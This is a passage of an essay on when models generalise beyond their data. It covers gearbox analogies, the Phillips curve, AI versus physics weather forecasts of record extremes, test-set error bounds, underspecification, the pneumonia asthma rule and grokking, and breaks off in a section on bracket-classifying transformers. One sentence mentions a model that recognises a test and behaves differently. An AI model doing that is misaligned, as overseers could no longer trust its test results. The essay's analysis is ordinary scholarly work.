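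The motor is weaker evidence for his view than the switch. A straight line fitted to the records, with the wheel at half the speed of the crank, also gives the right answer for the motor, although it doesn't model the gears. Boosted trees would fail because of the shape of their fitted function, which is flat above their highest cut-off speed. Knowing about the gears gives us a reason to trust the line beyond the data, which the fit alone does not. By contrast, every model fitted to records in which nobody had touched the switch fails when someone does.

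Readers of Wentworth's essays disagreed about whether having gears is a matter of degree. One argued that it is, because every model treats its smallest parts as black boxes. Wentworth holds that a model with some internal structure differs in kind from a model with none. Someone who has divided a gearbox into two halves and checked for hidden connections between them can predict what one half will do after a hammer hits the other, without any data on hammers. Wentworth's definition gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model describes any internal structure. But prediction under changed conditions depends on which changes the model's parts cover, and that is a matter of degree. For example, the model with two halves doesn't help predict what happens when a tooth breaks inside one of them.

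### The Phillips curve

Wentworth's main historical example is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. A. W. Phillips had found in almost a century of data that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and vice versa. This relationship, the Phillips curve, seemed to let governments keep unemployment low for good by accepting permanent inflation. In the 1970s central banks pursued higher inflation, and several countries had both high inflation and high unemployment for years.

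Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had separately predicted that the relationship would break down if people came to expect inflation. A simplified version of their reasoning starts with workers, who agree to wages on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap in real terms and employers hire more people. With invented numbers, the mechanism is

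unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. Suppose that people expected 2% inflation throughout the period in which economists collected their data. The formula then reduces to

unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

and a regression on the data would recover this line exactly. The two models agree until expectations change.

| Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment from the fitted line | Unemployment from the mechanism |
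|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 8% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| 6% | 8% | 3% | 6% |

A government that raises inflation to 8% lowers unemployment only until people expect 8%. If it then brings inflation down to 6%, inflation is still well above its old level and unemployment is higher than when it started.

The fitted line fails even though it consists of only two numbers and is about as readable as a model can be. A neural network trained on the same two columns would have failed too. But a learned model that also had expected inflation as an input, and data from years in which it varied, could have found the full formula by ordinary fitting. Economists learned from theory that expectations mattered before the existing data could have shown it.

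The episode is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help economists predict the effect of a change in policy, because Phelps and Friedman published before the breakdown. But it is a single case that became famous because the prediction came true, so it does not show how often models of an economy's mechanism are right.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that science relies on induction at all. In his view, scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them, rather than deriving them from observations. He thought evidence can show that a theory is false but never that it is true or probable. If he was right, Hume's argument doesn't undermine science, because scientists never make the inference that Hume questioned.

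Being refutable isn't enough to make an explanation good, because a myth can also make predictions that might turn out false. The physicist David Deutsch therefore added that a good explanation must be hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation derives the seasons by geometry from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and almost no part of it can change without spoiling the rest. Deutsch holds that such explanations have "reach", meaning that they are correct far beyond the cases that prompted them.

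Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, uses Deutsch's concept to explain why learned models often fail out-of-distribution. One of his examples is a network that played Breakout better than people but failed when the paddle was 3% higher on the screen. Another, from his own earlier work, is a model trained on explosives and propellants that predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, contrasts such failures with the prediction that the Sun will die in billions of years, which a record of past sunrises would not suggest.

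Elton tried to make "hard to vary" measurable by separating two quantities, both of which are better when low. Internal variability is how far a model can change without changing its predictions, and he proposes to measure it by the size of the Rashomon set. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data, and he proposes to measure it by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that reproduces the new data. However, he knew of no easy way to compute the size of the Rashomon set for a deep network, and no procedure can compute the shortest program in general. He gives no measurements for any actual model, so his claim that deep learning will never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation remains a conjecture.

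Elton's proposal conflicts with the work of Semenova and her co-authors. They welcomed a large Rashomon set because it probably contains a simple model, whereas for Elton it means that the model is easy to vary. Both can be right, because when many models fit equally well, a hospital is more likely to find a readable one but has less reason to believe that this model describes how the disease works.

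Critics of Popper have long argued that the problem of induction returns as soon as anyone uses a theory. A grue-like rival to the tilt theory, which agrees with it until 2030 and predicts endless summer afterwards, is also unrefuted, so the lack of a refutation doesn't explain why a farmer planning for winter in 2031 prefers the tilt theory. Deutsch can fairly call the rival a bad explanation because it is easy to vary (2031 would have done as well as 2030). But the farmer also needs a reason to expect good explanations to keep predicting better than bad ones, and appealing to their past success is the circular reasoning Hume identified. Popper could say that the farmer has no such reason and should act on the best-tested theory, but then his account gives no more assurance about next winter than Hume's did.

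Elton faces the same difficulty. He accepts, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that no method extrapolates better than another between randomly chosen datasets, so he restricts the comparison to data generated by physical phenomena. That restriction is an assumption about unseen cases. Looking for hard-to-vary explanations may still help people find theories, but it doesn't remove the need for such an assumption.

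### Finding the right mechanism

A model of a mechanism can be relied on under new conditions only if it describes the right mechanism. Good predictions don't guarantee this, as the two gearboxes show. *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020) describes a test with models of neural dynamics, the way nerve cells' activity changes over time. The models were flexible enough to fit many patterns but still interpretable, so each fitted model amounted to a hypothesis about the cells. Many of the models produced during fitting predicted the data equally well but did not match the correct hypothesis, so someone who understood one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the brain.

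Their remedy was to fit models to different samples of the data and keep the features the samples had in common. Chance patterns differ from one sample to the next, so a feature that comes only from noise is unlikely to recur. They illustrated the method on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys performing a task that required them to fix their gaze. The method deals with errors caused by noise, but it couldn't distinguish three gears from five, because every sample of crank and wheel rotations fits both equally well.

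Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of mechanism. In the 19th century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes worked out what physical flaws could have caused them. The rolls alone gave only six frequencies for each die, but Jaynes also knew which faces lie opposite each other, that the hollowed-out pips shift a die's centre of mass, and that a maker's last cut is probably the least accurate. As Wentworth recounts, Jaynes concluded that one axis of the white die differed slightly in length from the other two, and that this and the pips explained all of its bias. Anyone who found the die could check his conclusion with callipers.

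Even a correctly identified mechanism may change when conditions do. A strong enough motor would strip the teeth from the gears, and a model containing only the numbers of teeth cannot predict this. In the formula for unemployment, the factor of ½ might change if firms reviewed their prices more often during high inflation. A model of a mechanism is reliable under a change only if the change leaves the mechanism's parts as they were. Assuming that it will is making a claim about unobserved cases, as Hume pointed out in discussing the hidden powers of bread.

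A model can also be easy to read without describing any mechanism. Habaraduwa makes this point about regressions and decision trees, the most familiar readable models. A regression shows how much weight each input has, and a decision tree shows its cut-offs, but neither shows why an input matters or whether it causes the outcome. For example, a model predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, probably because of the treatment they received and not because of what asthma does to the lungs.

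In another example, Habaraduwa separates fitting from explaining too sharply. Astronomers lost sight of Ceres in 1801, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear. Habaraduwa calls this prediction without explanation, in contrast to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But the model Gauss fitted included those laws, since its six numbers describe an orbit that obeys them. He would have had little chance of finding Ceres by fitting a curve without that restriction to 22 observations.

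### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting allows a direct test, because models of the mechanism and learned models predict the same quantities for the same days. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, calculates future weather from differential equations that describe the atmosphere. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks that are trained on past weather and have no physical laws built in.

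Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; earlier version August 2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared physics-based and AI weather models on events more extreme than anything in the training data. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid point and calendar month. They then collected every case from 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

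Across all days, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all three networks at almost every lead time. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and his co-authors concluded that the networks behave as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data, while physical principles allow HRES to extrapolate.

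That explanation is plausible, but the networks' training could produce much the same pattern without a cap. Training that minimises squared error teaches a network to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 41°C and a 70% chance of reaching 35°C. The average is 36.8°C, so a network that has learned the probabilities perfectly will still not forecast a record, and on the days that reach 41°C its forecast will be 4.2 degrees too low. A forecaster who added three degrees to every forecast would be only 1.2 degrees out on those days, but much further out on the others. Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

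Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem, so they also compared how many records each model caught with how many of its warnings were correct, and HRES again did better. But a later study by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, had a more mixed result. It tested HRES and the operational versions of three networks on records from 2022. Its percentages for heat give the following numbers for every 1,000 records that occurred.

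| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. When the researchers scored only the days with records, HRES did best. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, the networks did better at longer lead times, although that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. They also measured how informative the forecasts were, separately from how well their values matched the outcomes. The forecasts from all four models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Which model is preferable depends on whether a missed heatwave or a needless warning does more harm.

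Networks that forecast probabilities avoid the problem with averages. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting points. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For heat records in 2022 forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based forecast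 issued 12 hours earlier.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic networks to face similar difficulties with records. That expectation was wrong for heat in 2022, or at least the difficulties did not make the networks worse than the physics-based ensemble. The result depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Two standard reconstructions of the year's weather contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, and only 317,268 are in both. The networks did clearly better on the first reconstruction, but on the second the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. The networks also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and his co-authors studied one variable in one year, and they don't rule out that networks have trouble extrapolating.

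A local record may also resemble weather the model has already seen elsewhere. A temperature that London has never had is ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on the whole globe has data from both. Zhang and colleagues cite the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because similar events had occurred elsewhere. The laws of physics were also the same in 2022 as in the training years. Forecasting a record is therefore closer to handling new inputs to the same mechanism than to handling a changed mechanism, and it doesn't test the kind of change that broke the Phillips curve.

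### What the physics contributes

Readability can't be the cause of any advantage HRES has on extremes. Nobody can follow a forecast through the calculation, because the model works at a spacing of a tenth of a degree, and a regular grid with that spacing has about 6.5 million points at each height. A meteorologist can still explain what each term in the equations stands for, so in Lipton's terms the model is largely decomposable but not simulatable.

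The equations in HRES restrict what it can predict. They relate temperature, pressure and wind in the same way on a record-breaking day as on a mild one, so they still apply beyond the most extreme value in the archive. A regression of tomorrow's temperature on today's has no comparable restriction. It would be far easier to follow than HRES, but nobody would have a physical reason to trust it on a day hotter than any in its data. People had to understand the atmosphere to write the equations, but the forecasts are just as good when the person using them understands neither.

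Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, fitting six numbers for each place and lead time to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction reduced the share of heat records hotter than every forecast from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext2, although the networks still had better Brier scores. Physics alone therefore did not forecast the records well, but simple fitting could correct much of the error.

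The networks depend on physics more than their design suggests. Their training data are reconstructions that a physics-based model produced from observations, and most of them still start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made in the same way. Developers could add more physics without making the networks easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest training them on extreme events simulated by climate models, or penalising forecasts that violate physical laws. They report that another network, FourCastNet, predicted tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. This suggests that at least some networks need examples of extreme events, which climate models could supply where the historical record has none. Wessel and colleagues recommend removing extreme events from the training data and measuring how much worse the forecasts become.

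## Whether a test record is enough to trust a model

Meteorologists compared HRES with neural networks by scoring their forecasts, without needing to trace how either kind of model produced them. If scores like these are always enough, people can judge how well a model generalises without interpreting it. A short calculation supports this view. The calculation is correct, but it relies on conditions that often fail once a model is in use.

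### One model and a thousand fresh cases

The guarantees for a model class had to allow for every rule that training could have returned. A hospital that tests one finished model on fresh patients has no such search to allow for. If the hospital fixed the model before the test, the bound for a finite class applies with only one rule in the class, so the model's error on m fresh cases lies within

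√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

of its true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, and for 10,000 patients it is about 1.4. The usual margin of error is narrower (1.8 points for 1,000 patients and an observed error rate of 9%), but it is an approximation, while this one holds for every error rate.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's complexity or interpretability. The guarantee based on the model class couldn't rule out any error rate for the network with 100,000 weights, but a test of that network on 10,000 fresh patients has a margin of 1.4 percentage points, the same as a test of CRB-65 would have. The hospital could calculate this margin without knowing whether a network, a score or a doctor had made the predictions.

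### Judging models as doctors judge drugs

Some philosophers conclude that a good enough test record justifies relying on an opaque model. Their position, reliabilism, is that people may trust the results of a process that is usually right, even if no one can explain how it works. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek defended a version of it for computer simulations. Grote (2023) discusses two versions for medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

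Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on test records. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help patients. Evidence-based medicine, the leading view of how doctors should weigh evidence, ranks randomised trials highest and expert opinion lowest, and treats knowledge of mechanisms as only indirect evidence that a treatment works. London wants the same standards for learned models. He thinks causal explanations of a model's output often mislead, because models learn associations and not causes. He also wants tests to measure what happens to patients, since a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to a better outcome.

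In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that trust in a model should rest on more than a trial. They would base it on validation, robustness checks, the model's history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. In their view, transparency can add to this but may not be enough alone.

Grote objects that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results often apply in ordinary practice, although philosophers dispute how far. A learned model can fail when it is used in another hospital in the same city. One network outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development, but it could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's standard too vague. They define a reliable model as one more likely to be correct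 than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a bad predecessor would qualify.

The example from Thailand counts against relying on a single trial, but not against reliabilism itself. Watching the network in use revealed the problem without anyone having to interpret the network. A reliabilist can therefore ask for a new test in each new place. But testers must first collect outcomes there, and a faulty model may harm patients in the meantime.

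### When the margin no longer applies

The calculation requires the test cases and the later cases to come from one source, so it gives no margin after a distribution shift. A shift does the most damage when a model relies on a shortcut. Grote cites a 2021 study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Held-out images from the same source would share these features.

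The hospital must also have chosen its final model before the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes many training runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs scored above 95%, with over a tenth fewer errors than average. The networks with the best scores had no advantage on new cases from the same source.

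Luck can have a large effect when there are many candidates. Suppose a hospital tests 100 models on the same 1,000 patients, each model has a true risk of 9%, and the models err independently. The best of them will typically have a test error of about 6.7%. If the hospital drew up the full list of candidates before the test, it can use the bound for a finite class, which gives a margin of 6.4 points for 100 candidates. It is harder to correct for what developers have learned from other people's results on the same test data. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that, strictly speaking, someone who has read a paper that used a dataset should not test a new design on it.

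The calculation also assumes that a model responds to a test case as it would to the same case in ordinary use, so we cannot rely on the margin for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently.

### Equal scores, different models

Underspecification is a further problem, because a good score does not identify which of many equally accurate models a hospital has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made this a prominent topic. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they are infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

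β − 1/D

so counts from the first weeks determine only this difference. For instance, β = 1.2 with D = 1 gives 0.2, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. Either way, infections grow by about 22% a day. But in the first case at most about 1.5% of the population is infected at any one time, and in the second the peak is about 48%. Held-out counts from the same weeks would fit both models equally well. Anyone can read the two parameters, and a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can reject at least one of the models.

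D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in real data, using linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster and be almost equally accurate. The researchers built 1,000 models, each using a different selection of variants, from the records of mostly British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. The models performed almost equally well on held-out British participants but varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 no relation.

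The researchers also trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so how much the copies differ in accuracy depends on the kind of shift.

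Later studies confirmed that the effect can be large, but not that it always is. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. In a third collection, the recogniser made the most errors on Black speakers. The 95% interval for that group's error rate, calculated from a single run, was 1.76 points wide, but the rates from the six runs differed by up to 4.68 points.

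Training on more varied data, 960 hours that included more difficult recordings, reduced the seed's influence on how unequal the error rates were between groups of speakers. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the seed's influence grew when the amount of clean speech rose from 100 to 460 hours.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the five seeds differed only in the order of the training examples. For the two types of network that generalised best, most seeds did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, but one or two did much worse on all three. By contrast, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports very little variation between seeds for five kinds of model on three tabular datasets, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. That is reassuring for hospitals, which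 keep many of their records as tables. However, changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit equally well. In the genetic study, for example, the variation came from choosing different inputs.

The seed matters less to a hospital that buys one finished model, because it can test that model. It matters when people compare methods or retrain a model, since the old record belongs to the old version. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging and added the variance due to seeds to the variance due to the test cases:

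SE² = SE²(test cases) + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between methods A and B, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across their seeds. If both standard deviations are one percentage point, the standard error can't fall below about 1.4 points, however many patients the researchers test. Even at that minimum, a method that leads by one point would have about a 24% chance of being worse. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead should be larger than about three points. They took their estimate of the variation across seeds from studies with a few hundred cases, so they may overstate the problem for larger datasets.

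### Scorzato's precondition

Scorzato draws a more general conclusion. In the abstract of the first version of his paper, he called interpretability "a precondition for assessing the reliability of any model". In the latest version, he instead calls it a precondition for a "plausible" assessment and explains that lower interpretability makes an assessment less plausible.

Scorzato distinguishes statistical errors from systematic ones. Statistical errors follow a known distribution, so people can estimate them from test results. Systematic errors include those due to a wrong model or unrepresentative data, and people can estimate them only by making further assumptions. In practice, scientists estimate them by comparing a model's predictions with those of serious alternatives. They usually agree on which alternatives to include, because established theories rest on few assumptions and few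 rivals are as simple and as accurate. But a deep network has countless variants that are no more complex, and nobody can say which belong in the comparison. Scorzato concludes that a network's error range is hard even to define, let alone calculate.

In Scorzato's unusual sense of the word, a model is "interpretable" if people can survey all the assumptions needed to reproduce its predictions. He doesn't require them to follow the steps from an input to an output, because hardly any modern scientific theory would meet that requirement. A simulation with millions of operations is interpretable if a few equations determine the result. By this standard, HRES is far more interpretable than GraphCast. Nobody knows which details of a network's training affect the outcome, so Scorzato counts the starting weights and the training data among its assumptions.

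The number of assumptions depends on the language used to state them, an objection that Muhlstein and others raised against description length. Scorzato replies that the basic terms must refer to things people can measure. If a description could use a network's own final output as a basic term, a network that separates photographs of cats and dogs would need only one parameter, a cut-off of one half. But changes too small to see in a photograph can move that output from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog", so he denies that anyone can measure it by looking at photographs. He admits that he hasn't ruled out a short description in measurable terms. It is also unclear whether his requirement excludes "grue", since people can check whether an emerald is grue by looking at its colour and the date.

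Scorzato's argument doesn't refute the calculation for a single model. That calculation requires only fresh cases from the same source as those the hospital will use the model on, not a class of alternatives. He is right that nobody can be sure future cases will come from that source, but this is as true of CRB-65 as of a network.

Scorzato is more persuasive about the limits of a model's use. Scientists usually state the conditions under which a theory applies in measurable quantities, so a user can check the conditions and withhold a prediction if they are not met. A hospital can also compare its patients with those in a network's training data, but it will always find differences, and it can't tell which ones matter unless it knows what the network relies on. Scorzato makes an exception for uses in which someone checks every result independently, as when a network suggests possible drugs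 for a laboratory to test.

### Grote's conditional defence

Grote, writing only about medicine, makes a weaker claim. He says that transparency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good generalisation. Developers could instead train a model on data so varied that unfamiliar cases are rare, or remove every misleading clue from the data. He doubts that either method would work alone, because privacy rules help to keep datasets small and there are too many possible clues to remove.

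Grote therefore favours models designed to be interpretable, provided that they predict about as well as opaque ones. If they don't, people have to weigh the risks. He would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that works consistently in different settings over one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others.

That preference assumes that the interpretable model is steadier. Grote accepts that the case against a trade-off is empirical and that new results could refute it. The experiments with additive models gave it only mixed support.

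Grote's main example is also inconclusive. In 2021 Alina Barnett and colleagues built a network that judges breast lesions by comparing them with typical examples, and trained it partly on regions that radiologists had marked. The radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91, and the network scored about seven points lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared. He classes the design as only moderately interpretable because most of it is still a deep network.

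Grote also argues, without relying on generalisation, that a doctor who can't see what a prediction is based on doesn't know when to overrule it. Even knowing the model's true risk exactly would not solve this problem, because that risk is an average and doesn't show which patients the model is wrong about.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk had a fault that held-out data could not reveal. Caruana and colleagues describe how it was found. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower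 risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

A held-out test could not expose the danger of sending such patients home, because the patients in it had received the same care. It would even have given a corrected model a worse score. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients died in intensive care and that 25% would have died at home. On held-out asthma patients, a model that predicts 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475, while one that predicts 25% has a worse score of 0.0875. But a doctor deciding whether to send such a patient home needs the 25% figure. Testing more patients from the same source would only confirm the wrong ranking. A test that exposed the fault would need data on deaths among asthma patients who had not received intensive care, and Caruana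 and his co-authors point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect such data.

Retraining the model with different random seeds would not have helped either, because when the training data contain a misleading association of this kind, every model that predicts those data as well as possible must include it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification.

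The researchers found the asthma pattern in the rule-based method and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. Nobody had found it by examining the networks. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

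Their worry was justified. About 20 years later, Caruana and his co-authors fitted a GA2M to 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than those of random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The model again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old method had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers recognised those patterns only in the newer model. Reading one model therefore doesn't fully show what another has learned from similar data.

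### What the doctors already knew

The rules "asthma lowers the risk" and "cancer raises the risk" were equally easy to read, and both were true of the data. Only readers who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more serious could see that the asthma rule was dangerous. Others could have taken it for a discovery.

Whether the rule is a fault also depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the same pneumonia model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which the data record. A doctor who might change a patient's care needs to know what would happen after the change.

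Sometimes medical knowledge doesn't settle the matter. Caruana and his co-authors only suspect that early and aggressive care explains the low risks their model assigns to patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease, and they want further investigation before anyone edits those parts of the model. The predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86, and nobody can tell why from the curve alone. They suggest that retirement may explain the first jump. The second could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it could be an accident of the fitting.

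Repairing the model takes the same kind of knowledge. Experts can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but they cannot learn from the data how large the increase should be. The model's test record also no longer supports it on this point, since a correct repair would probably lower its score on the held-out patients.

People can sometimes interpret a model that isn't readable. A tester could have changed only the asthma entry in patients' records and compared the network's predictions before and after, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. Doctors could then have rejected the resulting claim about the network for the same reason they rejected the rule. But a readable model displays effects that nobody thought to look for, while a tester has to choose which inputs to change. The GA2M's dataset has 46 inputs, few enough to check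 one at a time, but they form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three.

### From a score to a stated regularity

Without an interpretation of a model, a hospital can ask only whether the model's test score will hold for new patients. An interpretation gives the hospital a specific regularity to check, such as "pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others". Doctors can compare this claim with what they know about the lungs and with how their own hospital treats such patients.

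The GA2M's curve for heart rate shows how such a claim can help researchers anticipate a shift. When the researchers investigated the curve's odd shape, they found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The entry was zero in 91% of the records, apparently because whoever prepared the data had used zero for a normal or unmeasured rate. If another hospital entered a normal pulse as 80, the model would receive a value unlike any in its training data. Testing on held-out records would not reveal this problem, because they follow the same convention. A count of the recorded heart rates would also have revealed it, but it was the curve that prompted the researchers to check.

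A stated regularity is still a claim about unobserved cases, so Hume's question applies to it just as it applied to the score. Once doctors know that the low risk depends on intensive care, they can check whether their hospital admits asthma patients to it. But the policy may change or the treatment may become less effective, and the doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous also comes from earlier patients. The doctors do have more evidence to draw on, because physiology, admission policies and records from other hospitals all bear on a claim about asthma, while little except further testing bears on a score that nobody can explain.

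## Predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs from its internals

The neural networks in the pneumonia project had probably learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody found it by examining them. Researchers have since developed ways to study a network's internals. If they could use its internal workings on familiar inputs to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, a hospital would have some evidence about out-of-distribution performance before it had any patient outcomes to check.

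Much of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or brackets, and passes it through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At each position, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. The weights add up to one, and researchers can record them to see which tokens a head drew on most. To find out whether a part of the network matters, researchers disable it and measure how the outputs change, a method called ablation.

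### A general method that formed before test scores rose

An early success involved modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

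The researchers worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

where a and b are the numbers to be added and the sum runs over five values of k, called frequencies. In the network they studied most closely, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, the correct answer 13 leaves a difference of 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so each cosine is 1. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five frequencies, equally weighted, 21 scores about 1.4 and 13 scores 5. Ablation supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions considerably worse, while removing everything else improved them slightly.

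Nanda and colleagues then removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the intact network's errors on training and test pairs hardly changed. But removing the frequencies worsened its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was already coming to rely on the general method. Test performance jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

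This was hindsight, because the researchers had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such hindsight as typical of these measures. Nanda and colleagues also say that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. However, the survey reports a correct prediction by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. They predicted from this that a network could lose its ability to generalise if training continued on too few cases.

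The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so anyone could judge the finished network from its test score without knowing about the angles. Internal evidence would be more useful for choosing between networks with equal scores that behave differently out of distribution.

### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues created such networks on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

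- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
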